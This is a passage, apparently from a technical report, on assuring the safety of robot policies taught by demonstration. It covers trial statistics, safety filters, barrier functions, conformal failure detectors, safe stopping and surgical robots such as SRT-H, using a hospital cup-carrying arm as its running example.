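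A limit of one spill per 10,000 trips isn't especially strict. At that rate, a hospital group with 100 robot arms that each make 30 trips a day would have a spill about every three days. The robot in Rachman and colleagues' example makes 100 mistakes a day at 99% reliability, and would still make one a day at 99.99%.

Robot researchers run far fewer trials. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) says 10 to 60 trials are typical for each setting, because people have to reset the scene for each one and large policies run slowly. The table shows what could be concluded if every trial succeeded.

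| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The calculation also assumes that the test trips resemble those in use. Suppose the patient's posture, the lighting, the table's position, the bed rail and the type of cup each come in four variants, which makes 1,024 combinations. If the testers spread 30,000 trips evenly over them, each combination gets about 29, and a clean record only bounds its failure rate at about 10%. The overall figure of 1 in 10,000 would hold for a ward where all the combinations are equally common, but the rate could be much higher in a ward where most patients lie under blankets.

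The trials can also fail to be independent. Thirty thousand trips past the same dummy in the same bed may repeat one situation many times, and would never expose a fault that occurs only when the patient reaches for the cup.

Developers can reduce the number of physical trials by running thousands of trips in a simulator, provided they have evidence that it reproduces the failures that matter. They can also record how close the cup came to a hand, instead of only whether it touched. This uses more of the information in each trip, but predicting accidents from near misses assumes that accidents are more extreme versions of ordinary trips, which may not be true when a patient suddenly sits up.

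Another option is to combine safeguards. Suppose the policy and a separate proximity sensor each fail to keep the cup away from a hand less than once in 100 tests. If their failures are independent, they fail together less than once in 10,000. About 300 clean trials of each would then support roughly the same claim as 30,000 trials of the complete robot. Hawkins and colleagues accept that equipment without machine learning can reduce the burden on the learned component in this way. But if a blanket hides the hand from both the camera and the sensor, the failures aren't independent and the calculation underestimates the risk.

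### A careful test of robot policies

Small samples can still be useful if the testing is careful. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating robot policies, includes an example report comparing two policies that pick up an energy bar. The evaluator ran each policy 20 times from ten starting arrangements without knowing which policy was running. The guide recommends describing the robot's behavior as well as counting successes, since the details can be informative even when the counts are too close to show which policy is better.

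The TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute used this approach on a larger scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The team trained policies of the Diffusion Policy type on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering many tasks, then trained them further on individual tasks and compared them with policies trained on only one task. The comparison included 1,800 trials on real robots and many more in simulation.

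The team ran all the policies in random order on each starting arrangement before moving to the next, which kept changes in lighting from favouring one policy. The evaluators didn't know which policy they were watching, and an image laid over the live camera view helped them put the objects back in the same places. Each policy had 50 real trials per task and condition.

The team also used a sequential test to compare success rates. If a tester runs an ordinary statistical test after every trial and stops as soon as it shows a difference, the risk of a false result rises above the stated 5%, because random variation could produce a false result at any of the checks. A sequential test sets a stricter threshold to keep the total risk below 5%.

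Overall, the policies with broad training outperformed the others, and their advantage grew in unfamiliar conditions. On 16 simulated tasks that had been part of the broad training, they were clearly better on 3 in normal conditions and on 10 when the team changed the conditions. In real-world tests, a policy trained only to set a breakfast table never completed the task. A broadly trained policy did better with 15% of the task's demonstrations.

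These results are strong evidence about which training method works better, but they don't show that either kind of policy is safe. The team made the tasks difficult, aiming for success rates near 50%, where differences are easiest to see. Even 50 trials without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%.

The study also measured how reliably people record what a robot does. A second group rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the original record of success or failure in 2.3% of cases. That rate of disagreement hardly affects a comparison between success rates of 40% and 70%. But if a robot failed once in 10,000 trials, the same rate would produce about 230 disputed records for every real failure. A spill would probably be easier to recognise than a badly set table, but a hospital would still need a precise definition of a spill and a reliable way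 to detect one.

The team also could not simply replace real trials with simulated ones, because two tasks had higher success rates on real robots than in simulation. In one of them, turning a mug the right way up, the simulator had stopped many attempts before the robot could finish. The team had not yet found the reason for the gap in the other task.

More recent methods need fewer trials to compare policies. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a sequential test that can use partial progress as well as success or failure. It required up to 70% less testing than standard methods with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% less than the best earlier sequential tests. But when the only evidence is a run of trials without failures, the rule of three applies whatever the stopping rule. A policy with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still have about a 41% chance of completing 9,000 trials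 in a row without failing.

### When the robot changes

Test results apply only to the version of the policy that was tested. The TRI LBM Team notes that its statistics describe individual saved copies of the networks and don't account for randomness in training. Retraining on the same data could produce a policy that fails in different ways, as Codevilla and colleagues found with their driving networks.

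Training a policy on more demonstrations of a task can also make it worse at that task. In one of TRI LBM Team's simulated tasks, the robot had to turn a cup upside down. After further training on this task, the policy succeeded in 33.5% of trials, substantially less often than before. In 89 of 200 trials, the robot never left its starting position.

After the evaluations were complete, the team also found an error in how it had prepared the training data. Correcting such an error produces a new policy, and the old tests are only indirect evidence of how that policy behaves. Fixing a known fault can therefore leave a hospital with less evidence than before, even if the new policy is better.

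The policy can stay the same while its circumstances change. A longer gripper holds the cup further from the wrist, so the same joint speeds carry it along a different path. Another ward may have darker floors or tables that reflect the light. Hawkins and colleagues give the medical example of a model that predicts deaths among patients in intensive care. It is very sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria, which vary with the number of free beds, so it can become less accurate without any change to its software.

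Freezing the policy is the simplest response, but it conflicts with another approach to robot safety. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the company iMerit argues that robots must keep learning from unexpected situations and failures, and that a developer earns trust by showing that this process works. But if the arm learns from every near miss, its policy changes constantly, and the evidence from 30,000 earlier trips becomes harder to apply to the current policy.

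A workable compromise is to collect data continuously but release new versions only occasionally. The developer can keep every past failure as a test, compare the old and new policies from the same starting positions, and use the results to decide how much more testing is needed. Replaying stored camera images through both policies is an easy first check, but policies with similar outputs on recordings may still behave differently on real trips. Hospitals also need to decide in advance which changes, such as a new gripper or a new ward, require retesting.

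Some evidence can still accumulate in use if the policy is frozen. If the arm made 30 supervised trips a day on each of ten wards, it would reach 30,000 trips in 100 days. The hospital would have to accept the risk to patients during those trips, and would learn little if the developer released a new version every month.

### General rules for robots

General robot safety rules deal with some of these problems, but they don't provide a test that shows a learned policy is safe. ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, requires manufacturers (Part 1) and the companies that install robots (Part 2) to assess risks and add protective measures, such as emergency stops and limits on speed or force. These requirements apply mainly to the safety functions around the robot, whatever software performs the task. A factory can therefore put a robot running a poorly understood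 policy behind a fence. The hospital arm can't be fenced off because it has to work next to patients, and the standard excludes medical and health care uses.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess machinery in which self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour performs a safety function. Such machinery must also stay within its defined task and space for movement. Anyone who later modifies a machine in a way that creates a new hazard or increases a risk may take on the manufacturer's legal duties. These rules may not cover every robot taught by demonstration, because a frozen policy may not count as self-evolving, and a policy for carrying a cup doesn't necessarily perform a safety function.

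Humanoid robots are a further difficulty because many have to keep moving to stay upright. An emergency stop that cuts the power can make the robot fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A planned standard, ISO 25785-1, addresses industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance. In October 2026, Koetsier reported that companies expected humanoids to work outside safety cages within 18 months, although the standards for this were far from ready. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) had found a similar lag in a review of 121 studies, most of which concentrated on physical safety and paid less attention to standards.

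## Safety filters, failure detectors and what they guarantee

A *safety filter* is a component that sits between a learned policy and the motors, checks each proposed action, and alters or blocks any that would take the robot out of a set of safe states. A simple filter is easier to verify than the policy itself. Developers can add one without changing the policy, and can often keep the same filter when the policy changes.

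### Barrier functions

A filter has to act while harm can still be avoided. An arm 10 centimetres from a patient's hand may already be unable to stop in time. Engineers therefore look for a *control-invariant set*, a set of states in which the robot always has at least one action that keeps it inside the set. The basic test, which Nagumo published in 1942, is that at every point on the edge of the set, the robot must be able to move inwards or along the edge.

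A *control barrier function* $h$ extends this test to the inside of the set. It is positive inside, zero on the edge and negative outside, and the robot must always have an action that satisfies

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all. A Lyapunov function proves that a motion reaches its target, but a barrier function only keeps the robot inside the set.

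Suppose the hospital arm moves in a straight line towards a patient's hand, and the cup must stay at least 20 centimetres away. If $x$ is the distance in centimetres, then $h = x - 20$. While the hand stays still and the cup approaches at speed $v$, $h$ falls at the rate $v$, so the condition becomes

$$v \le \alpha\,(x - 20).$$

The table uses $\alpha = 0.5$ per second and a policy that always proposes 15 centimetres per second.

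| Distance (cm) | $h$ | Highest permitted speed (cm/s) | Speed after filtering (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| 50 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 22 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter changes nothing until the cup is 50 centimetres from the hand. Six seconds later the cup is 21.5 centimetres away, and it never reaches 20. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter would not slow the arm until the cup was 27.5 centimetres away, and would then brake it harder. If somebody knocks the cup to 18 centimetres, $h$ is −2, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the arm must back away at 1 centimetre per second or faster.

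When the arm can move in several directions, the filter usually picks the permitted velocity closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top u \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

Here $u_\pi$ is the policy's velocity, and $\nabla h$ points in the direction in which $h$ rises fastest. When the cup is 30 centimetres from the hand, the policy might output a velocity of 12 centimetres per second towards the hand and 9 sideways. The filter then reduces the speed towards the hand to 5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the cup can still go around the hand.

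### What the proof depends on

The proof needs a model of how the arm and the patient move. The example assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. A real arm that brakes at 50 centimetres per second squared travels another 2.25 centimetres from a speed of 15 centimetres per second, so $h$ has to allow for the stopping distance. Braking harder shortens that distance but can spill the water. The patient moves too, and if her hand comes towards the cup at 10 centimetres per second when they are 30 centimetres apart, the arm has to retreat at 5 centimetres per second. If she can reach out at a metre per second and the arm can't retreat that fast, no action satisfies the condition at the edge of the set, so the set isn't control-invariant.

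Ahmed and colleagues consider reliable models of this kind hard to build from the small, noisy datasets that robots collect outside laboratories.

The developer also has to specify what counts as unsafe. Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeMimic* that filters usually need these limits written as explicit formulas, which is unrealistic in new surroundings.

Finally, the filter needs correct perception. If the camera software places the hand 8 centimetres further away than it is, a filter set to keep a distance of 20 centimetres keeps only 12.

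Even when everything works, the cup may never arrive, because the arm can wait indefinitely while a patient rests her hand beside the delivery spot.

### Learning the barrier from demonstrations

One way to avoid writing the limits by hand is to infer the barrier function from the expert's behaviour. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, adapted the classifier from generative adversarial imitation learning, which separates the robot's behaviour from the expert's. They built the classifier from a function $h$ and scored each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by

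$$h(s') - h(s) + \alpha(h(s)),$$

where $\alpha(\cdot)$ is now an increasing function. The score is zero or higher when the step satisfies the barrier condition. Training therefore raises it for the expert's steps and lowers it for the robot's.

This approach treats everything the expert did as safe and everything the robot tries as unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues call these simplifying assumptions and warn that the result may rule out safe behaviour the expert did not show. The nurse's habit of passing 12 centimetres from a patient's hand would also count as safe.

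The researchers trained the robots in simulation and tested each version 20 times on real hardware, with obstacles in new arrangements. Two versions without the barrier hit obstacles in 10 and 6 trials and never reached the goal. The two versions with the barrier hit nothing. The one that planned its route using $h$ reached the goal 13 times, while the one with an ordinary learned policy reached it once. Zero collisions in 20 trials is compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%. Training encourages $h$ to satisfy the barrier condition but doesn't ensure that it does, so the mathematical guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the learned function.

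### A safe region based on what the policy can recognise

Ahmed and colleagues define the safe region as the states from which the goal is visible and the policy's own vision network can interpret the view. Their method doesn't require a model of the surroundings or retraining the policy.

To build the region, the method starts from the recorded positions of the robot's hand and generates many nearby ones, with more of them close to the goal. Each position gets a visibility score, which is highest when the goal is in the centre of the image and drops to zero when it leaves the frame. Each position also gets a recognisability score. To calculate it, software reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from the demonstration images and renders what the camera would see from that position. The policy's vision network converts this picture into 512 numbers. The further these are from the numbers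 for the demonstration images, the lower the score. Other checks remove positions that are too close to the table, at an unusual distance from the goal or at an unusual angle.

$h$ is the product of the two scores. If the patient's table is near the centre of the picture (0.9) but the view is fairly unfamiliar (0.5), the product is 0.45. Ahmed and colleagues intend $h$ to be negative outside the region, but the product of two scores between 0 and 1 can't be negative, so a working version has to subtract a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.3, this position would be inside the region by a margin of 0.15.

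A recovery controller then keeps the robot in the region by making the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies the barrier condition. (The paper prints this constraint with the inequality reversed, which at the edge would push the robot outwards and contradict its own boundary condition.)

In the real-world test, a robot arm with a camera on its hand had to pick up a coloured sweet and drop it into a white bin. The researchers trained two kinds of diffusion policy on 40 demonstrations. On a clear table, the policies succeeded in 55% to 70% of trials on their own and in 84% to 87% with the recovery controller. The controller helped more when the researchers started the arm in unfamiliar positions and disturbed it on the way, or added unfamiliar objects. In those trials, success rates were 42% to 58% without recovery and 79% to 84% with it.

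This is good evidence that keeping a policy within familiar views makes it more reliable, but weaker evidence for the execution guarantee, which is that the policy achieves its best success rate inside the region. Ahmed and colleagues also state a stronger guarantee, that a robot that stays in the region always reaches the goal eventually. Yet about 15% of trials failed with the recovery controller running, although the researchers describe its paths as staying entirely inside the region. Some failures may have been missed grasps, which $h$ doesn't take into account. The researchers also tested the execution guarantee only empirically, by measuring the policy's best success rate without recovery and checking that it did at least as well with recovery.

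The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The robot can move its hand in any direction, and the commanded velocity determines the motion.
- Nothing blocks the view of the goal unless it also did so in the demonstrations.
- The robot starts near the demonstrated states, and the demonstrations cover the views around the goal well.
- The goal stays where it is, since a different goal needs a new region.

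None of these is about harm. On the ward, $h$ would measure how well the arm can see the bedside table, so a patient's hand next to the cup would lower $h$ only if it blocked the view or made the picture look unfamiliar. The recovery controller could move hot water closer to the patient to get a better view of the table. A hospital would need a separate barrier for the distance to people, and the two barriers could conflict.

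### Always keeping a way out

A filter can also require that the robot always has a fallback, such as an emergency stop or a simple evasive movement. In 2022, Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, applied this idea to driving. Their method permits an action only if some later manoeuvre keeps the car safe whatever the other drivers do. Let $d(s) \le 0$ mean that state $s$ is safe. The worst-case danger of action $a$ in state $s$ is

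$$w(s,a) = \min_{\text{own later actions}}\;\max_{\text{others' actions}}\;\max_{\text{later times}}\; d,$$

and the car may take the action if $w \le 0$.

A computer can't check infinitely many actions, so it checks a sample and uses a limit on how quickly $w$ can change. Suppose it checks one speed for the hospital arm and finds $w = -6$, so in the worst case the cup clears the patient's hand by 6 centimetres more than necessary. If changing the speed by 1 centimetre per second can change this margin by at most 2 centimetres, every speed within 3 centimetres per second of the checked speed is also safe.

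The worst case assumed in a safety proof has to exclude some possibilities, or the robot can hardly move. If a patient's hand can approach from any direction at a metre per second and the arm can retreat at only 20 centimetres per second, the hand closes a gap of 60 centimetres in 0.75 seconds. No retreat is then safe, so the arm could never bring the cup to the bed. The developer could assume that the patient can't reach beyond a certain distance, but the proof would no longer hold if she got out of bed.

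Geiger and Straehle also found that adding a filter after training can worsen imitation, because altering the policy's actions takes the robot to states that the policy wouldn't have reached by itself and may not have been trained for. They proved that the imitation error can then grow with the square of the horizon, whereas it grows linearly if the policy trains with the filter in place. The robot stays inside the safe set either way, but a policy trained without the filter may get stuck or do the task badly. In experiments on recordings of real motorway traffic, their filtered policy imitated drivers nearly as well as unconstrained policies did.

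*Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) places a fast controller below the learned policy to correct for gusts, changes in load and other differences between the real machine and its model. The training method penalises errors that the robot's dynamics would amplify. Together, the training method and the controller give a mathematical limit on how far the robot's behaviour strays from the expert's. The proof assumes a known basic model of the machine, and the researchers tested the design in numerical experiments.

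### Failure detectors and conformal prediction

Filters protect against hazards that somebody has described. A failure detector looks for signs of trouble without a list of possible failures. It scores each moment of a rollout, usually by how unusual the camera images or the policy's actions are, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

*Conformal prediction* is a way to set this threshold from past rollouts. Suppose the arm has made 19 successful trips, and the developer notes the highest score in each. If the next successful trip is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. The chance that it comes top is 1 in 20. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores therefore limits the chance of a false alarm on a successful trip to 5%. For $N$ trips and a permitted rate $\alpha$ (here a probability), the threshold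 is the score in position

$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

when the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. A limit of 1% takes at least 99 successful trips. The method works for any score, however badly designed, and doesn't require a model of the robot.

The guarantee is based only on successful trips, so it does not limit how many failures the detector will miss. Even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Developers have to measure how many failures a detector catches by testing it on failures they have managed to collect.

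Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, using 320 failed and 80 successful rollouts of a surgical robot, some real and some simulated. Their detector learns from successful demonstrations how the camera view normally changes over four steps, given the commands sent to the robot. It then scores how poorly the actual view fits. For example, if the robot closes its gripper and lifts but the needle stays on the table, the view doesn't match the commands.

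With a camera on the instrument, the detector caught 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms on 2.5% of successes. Three more training runs brought the averages to 93.4% and 4.7%. With a fixed camera further away, the same method caught only 46.2% of failures. The method did better on failures that the researchers had caused deliberately (98.7%) than on the policy's own (87.8%), which are closer to what a hospital would see. Half of the 14 missed failures involved placing a ring badly over a post.

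These rates could still mean many false alarms on a ward. If the arm fails on 1 trip in 100, 10,000 trips would produce about 96 correct alarms and 248 false ones. Nurses might start to ignore the alarms. The average delay before an alarm was 0.98 seconds, so the detector would react about as quickly as a supervising nurse who needs a second.

### When conditions change

The 5% limit holds only if new successful trips are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them all together would make no statistical difference. If the developer sets the threshold using daytime trips, every image may look unusual at night, and the arm could raise an alarm on most trips even though it delivers every cup. A new gripper or a retrained policy can have the same effect. The developer can collect new trips and reset the threshold, but only after noticing the change.

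In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), Römer, Kobras and colleagues tried to separate unfamiliar situations from actual failures by combining two signals. The first rises when the images are unfamiliar. The second measures how scattered the movements are when the policy generates many possible next ones. At the water jug, half the movements might go left and half right, forming two tight groups, so the score would stay low. It would rise if the movements pointed in all directions.

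The table shows the share of failures caught, followed by the share of successes with a false alarm, averaged over five tasks.

| Type of threshold | Alarm if both signals are high | Alarm if either signal is high |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal, varying during the task | 72% / 16% | 98% / 82% |
| Conformal, constant | 59% / 13% | 93% / 57% |
| Simpler varying threshold | 91% / 35% | 100% / 95% |

The detector that caught 91% of failures used the simpler threshold, which isn't covered by the proof that limits false alarms. Where the proof does apply, the chosen settings should have kept false alarms at 10% or less, but the rates were 13% and 16%, probably because the tests included altered objects and starting positions, which break the assumption of exchangeability. Römer and colleagues also used the same rollouts to train the detector and set its threshold, although the proof strictly requires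 separate rollouts. They suggest using either signal alone when a failure could endanger people, though this produces many more false alarms.

### After the alarm

An alarm helps only if the robot can then do something safer. Huang and colleagues leave recovery to future work. The usual response for an arm bolted to a factory floor is to stop, but the hospital arm may be holding a cup of hot water over a patient when the alarm sounds. Stopping would leave the cup where she could knock it, and a sudden stop could spill the water. Cutting the power might make the gripper drop the cup.

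The arm could instead go back the way it came. Bahety and colleagues' robot does this while adapting a task from a video of a person. Separate networks, trained in simulation, predict collisions, excessive force, loss of grip and other failures for each candidate movement. If no movement looks safe, the robot returns to an earlier position and tries another approach, such as a different grasp. Retracing a path makes sense when the surroundings haven't changed, but the patient may have moved her arm into the space behind the cup.

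Stopping is harder still for humanoids, which need power to stay upright. *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, describes work with Siemens on a gentler procedure, in which the robot first moves to a standing position with its arms at its sides. Even this can be dangerous if people are nearby, the floor is slippery or the robot is holding something. The researchers therefore built a monitor, PRISM, that warns an operator when the robot may be unable to stop safely.

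*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains how PRISM learns. A simulator starts the stopping procedure from many different states and records whether it ends safely, and a network learns to predict the outcome. The computer then runs more simulations from the kinds of states where the predictions were worst, and retrains the network. The monitor's warnings therefore depend on how well the simulator represents floors, loads and bystanders.

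The stopping movement can also be learned. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) trains one policy to stop the robot and a separate estimator to predict whether a stop is still possible. The policy uses the robot's balance, joint readings and previous action. It receives no map of the surroundings and no information about the task, so it can be used for many tasks on the same robot, but it can't adjust the stop to avoid a child or keep a cup level.

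For the hospital arm, the developer could choose a safe waiting position for each part of the trip, such as holding the cup upright above the trolley until a nurse comes. The filter would let the arm continue only while it could still reach one of these positions. It would also have to allow for the detector's delay, because the arm may move for another second before the alarm sounds. If the arm couldn't retreat safely from some point above the bed, it shouldn't carry hot water there.

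## Robots taught by demonstration in hospitals

Some hospital robots hold surgical instruments inside a patient's body. Others deliver supplies, lift patients, feed people or help staff. Very few robots of either kind in use in late 2026 learned their behaviour from demonstrations.

The best-known surgical robot, da Vinci, is a teleoperation system in which a surgeon at a console controls every movement of the instruments. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy.

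Delivery robots such as Aethon's TUG follow routes that conventional software plans on a stored map of the building. Rachman and colleagues describe robotic medical assistants as early attempts, and most robots in use anywhere as single-purpose machines. Obi, a feeding robot for people who can't lift a spoon, does use demonstration. A carer moves its arm to where the user wants the food, and the robot stores that position. This is the simplest form of kinesthetic teaching, because the robot records one point and doesn't generalise from it.

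### A feeding robot outside the laboratory

Gordon, Nanavati and colleagues at the University of Washington used demonstrations for a harder part of the same job, getting food onto a fork. In *Towards General Single-Utensil Food Acquisition with Human-Informed Actions* (2023), they recorded how people skewer, scoop and twirl different foods. They described every movement with the same set of numbers, grouped similar movements and kept 11 typical ones. The robot picked up a variety of foods at least 80% of the time with these 11 movements, a rate users had said would be good enough at home.

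*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-Assisted Feeding System for Out-of-Lab Use* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes later tests of a system that built on this work. Six people with motor impairments used the robot to feed themselves a meal in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room, and one of them also used it at home for ten meals over five days. The robot again picked up food about 80% of the time.

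That rate is acceptable because a missed bite does no harm and the user can try again. The more dangerous movement, bringing a fork to someone's face, relied on conventional planning software, with a force sensor and a stop button to halt the arm. The designers therefore used imitation where failure did little harm, but a surgical robot has fewer tasks of that kind.

### How SRT-H learned part of an operation

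The best-documented surgical system taught by demonstration is the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer, or SRT-H. Kim, Chen and colleagues (*SRT-H*, 2025) trained it to perform one stage of gallbladder removal (cholecystectomy). Before the gallbladder can be taken out, the robot must close off a duct that carries bile and an artery. It puts three clips on each and cuts between the clips. The 17 tasks in this stage are the initial grasp, six clip placements, two cuts, and a return to the starting position after every clip and cut.

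*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that two non-clinical research assistants recorded the demonstrations after a surgical resident had trained them. One of the two made about 94% of the recordings. Axel Krieger, who leads the work at Johns Hopkins University, however, told Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the method learns by watching expert surgeons.

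The assistants operated a research version of the da Vinci robot on pig gallbladders from an animal organ supplier, still attached to the liver. A computer stored the positions of the instruments and images from an endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists thirty times a second. The assistants repeated every task with clips that didn't lock and scissors they didn't fully close, so that they could get many recordings from each organ. They clipped and cut for real only in the last repetition. Software altered the cutting data so that the scissors appeared to close. The 34 organs yielded more than 18,000 demonstrations of about four seconds each.

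More than 5,000 of these were recovery demonstrations. The assistant deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place, for example beside the tube instead of around it, and then corrected the mistake. Krieger said that predicting the robot's likely errors was part of the project's most complex work.

SRT-H uses two networks. Every three seconds, the upper network takes the five latest endoscope images and outputs the next task, a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct itself, and a verbal correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower network receives the correction if the flag is set and the task otherwise. It combines this instruction with the camera images to generate about two seconds of movement. The project page for *SRT-H* (2025) mentions a form of DAgger for the upper network, which adjusts the verbal instructions rather than the movements.

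The instructions are in ordinary language, so a surgeon can read them and override them by voice. These instructions are sometimes wrong. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that the upper network chose the correct next task 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but picked the right correction, out of 18 types, only 70% of the time. A wrong correction lasts about three seconds before a new instruction replaces it. This is harmless if the clip applier is in open space, but may not be if it is closing on a duct.

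### What eight organs can show

Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H on eight gallbladders that it hadn't trained on. It completed all 17 tasks on each without anyone intervening in its movements, though people reloaded the clips and changed the instruments. It corrected itself about six times per procedure, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*.

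SRT-H took nearly 41% longer than an expert surgeon, though it moved the instruments less, and more smoothly. Krieger said his team deliberately ran the robot slowly so they would have time to step in. The comparison involved only one surgeon, and the robot and the surgeon both used instruments that imitated clipping and cutting without doing either, so it gives little idea of how the robot compares with surgeons in general.

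Krieger told Science Friday that the robot did the second of three large parts of the operation, so the headline about a "full operation" is wrong. People had already done the dissection that exposes the two tubes, which is when surgeons make sure that they have identified the right ones. Mistaking the main bile duct for the duct that should be cut is among the most serious errors in this operation. Because people did that step, the robot's performance doesn't show whether it could avoid this error.

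The training organs were also favourable, because Hansen and colleagues excluded the roughly 10% with tubes that crossed or branched abnormally. Their tasks refer to the "left tube" and the "right tube", names that only make sense when the anatomy is ordinary. If the team screened the eight test organs the same way, the result applies only to ordinary anatomy.

With eight successes in eight attempts, the true failure rate could still be up to 31%, at 95% confidence. Counting the 136 completed tasks instead gives an upper limit of 2.2% per task, but a robot that failed that often on each of 17 tasks would still fail in 31% of procedures. Surgeons injure the bile duct in roughly 3 in 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. By the rule of three, showing that a robot does no worse would take about 1,000 operations without an injury.

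The test is better evidence about recovery. The robot corrected itself six times per procedure, or nearly 50 times across eight organs, and completed every procedure. This supports using recovery demonstrations for small misplacements like those the assistants had practised, but it doesn't show whether the robot could handle a torn artery.

### Live animals

Krieger said in July 2025 that tests in live pigs would come next, followed by a first study in humans. Yee and colleagues, from Seoul National University and the company Rosota, reported in a September 2026 preprint that a policy learned from demonstrations had removed the appendix in three of four live rabbits.

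The team collected the demonstrations without a robot. Most keyhole surgery still uses hand-held instruments, and usually only the video is kept, so the team attached a small sensor unit to the shaft of each instrument. A rigid instrument that passes through a fixed port in the abdominal wall can only tilt in two directions, rotate and slide in or out. The unit measures these movements and how far the jaws are open. Surgeons recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four live rabbits, a little over two hours in total. The team then trained a diffusion policy on these demonstrations.

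Before that, the researchers had used a simulator to compare 31 versions of the policy, trained on dead rabbits. Error on recordings was again a poor guide to safety. It fell steadily as the team let training adjust more layers of the vision network, but the share of simulated attempts in which the robot pushed dangerously against the port or the tissue rose from 6% to 69%.

Timing mattered just as much. In the first version of the sensor unit, the depth reading arrived about a third of a second later than the angles. A policy trained without correcting this delay had a lower error on recordings than one trained with the correction, but it lifted the appendix in 19% of simulated attempts rather than 81%. The team also withheld the jaw position from the policy's inputs, because a policy that received it learned to keep closed jaws closed, the same causal confusion that kept simulated cars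 waiting at green lights.

In the test, the surgeon placed the instruments in each new rabbit, handed control to the policy and pressed a key when it should move to the next phase of the operation. The phase-recognition network, meant to do this automatically, matched the surgeon's choice of phase only 24.6% of the time. In three rabbits, the policy went from the first grasp to the final cut in 15 to 34 seconds. It cut by electrosurgery, which heats tissue with a high-frequency current. In the fourth rabbit, a separate safety function stopped one arm at the handover because the arm was too close to its joint limits, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals were alive a week later.

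Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 19% and 99%. The appendixes were presumably healthy, whereas surgeons usually remove inflamed ones that may have burst. Still, the experiment included blood flow and breathing, unlike SRT-H's test.

Two other live-animal projects are easy to confuse with this one. The Chinese University of Hong Kong reports that its system performed tasks such as picking up gauze and clipping blood vessels in a live animal, but Yee and colleagues describe the system's policies as trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Humanoid robots removed gallbladders from two live pigs in 2026, but surgeons controlled them remotely throughout (Li, 2026, *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery*). According to the American College of Surgeons, these operations were slower than standard robotic surgery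 and needed occasional recalibration.

### Why patients make assurance harder

Surgical robots can be trained on many demonstrations but few anatomies. SRT-H's 18,000 recordings contain at most 34 different anatomies, because each organ supplied about 540 recordings. If 1 patient in 100 has a particular variation, there is a 71% chance that a random sample of 34 contains no example of it, and deliberately excluding unusual organs makes such gaps certain.

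Living tissue also stretches, tears, bleeds and moves with each breath while the robot works on it, and smoke or fluid can cover the lens. The SRT-H team poured red dye over an organ and the robot still performed well, but dye only changes how the scene looks, whereas a bleeding artery covers the view again as fast as the surgeon clears it. A safety filter would need a model of how the tissue responds to force, and such models are still poor. Yee and colleagues used standard values for organ stiffness in their simulator and trusted it only to rank designs, since simulated results with soft tissue often don't hold in reality.

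Serious complications are rare when the surgeon is skilled, and it would be unethical to cause one in a patient to obtain a demonstration. The recovery demonstrations for SRT-H cover only mistakes that the assistants could repeat many times on dead tissue. A patient most needs help during a complication, but the review *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes policies learned by imitation as brittle in such unfamiliar situations.

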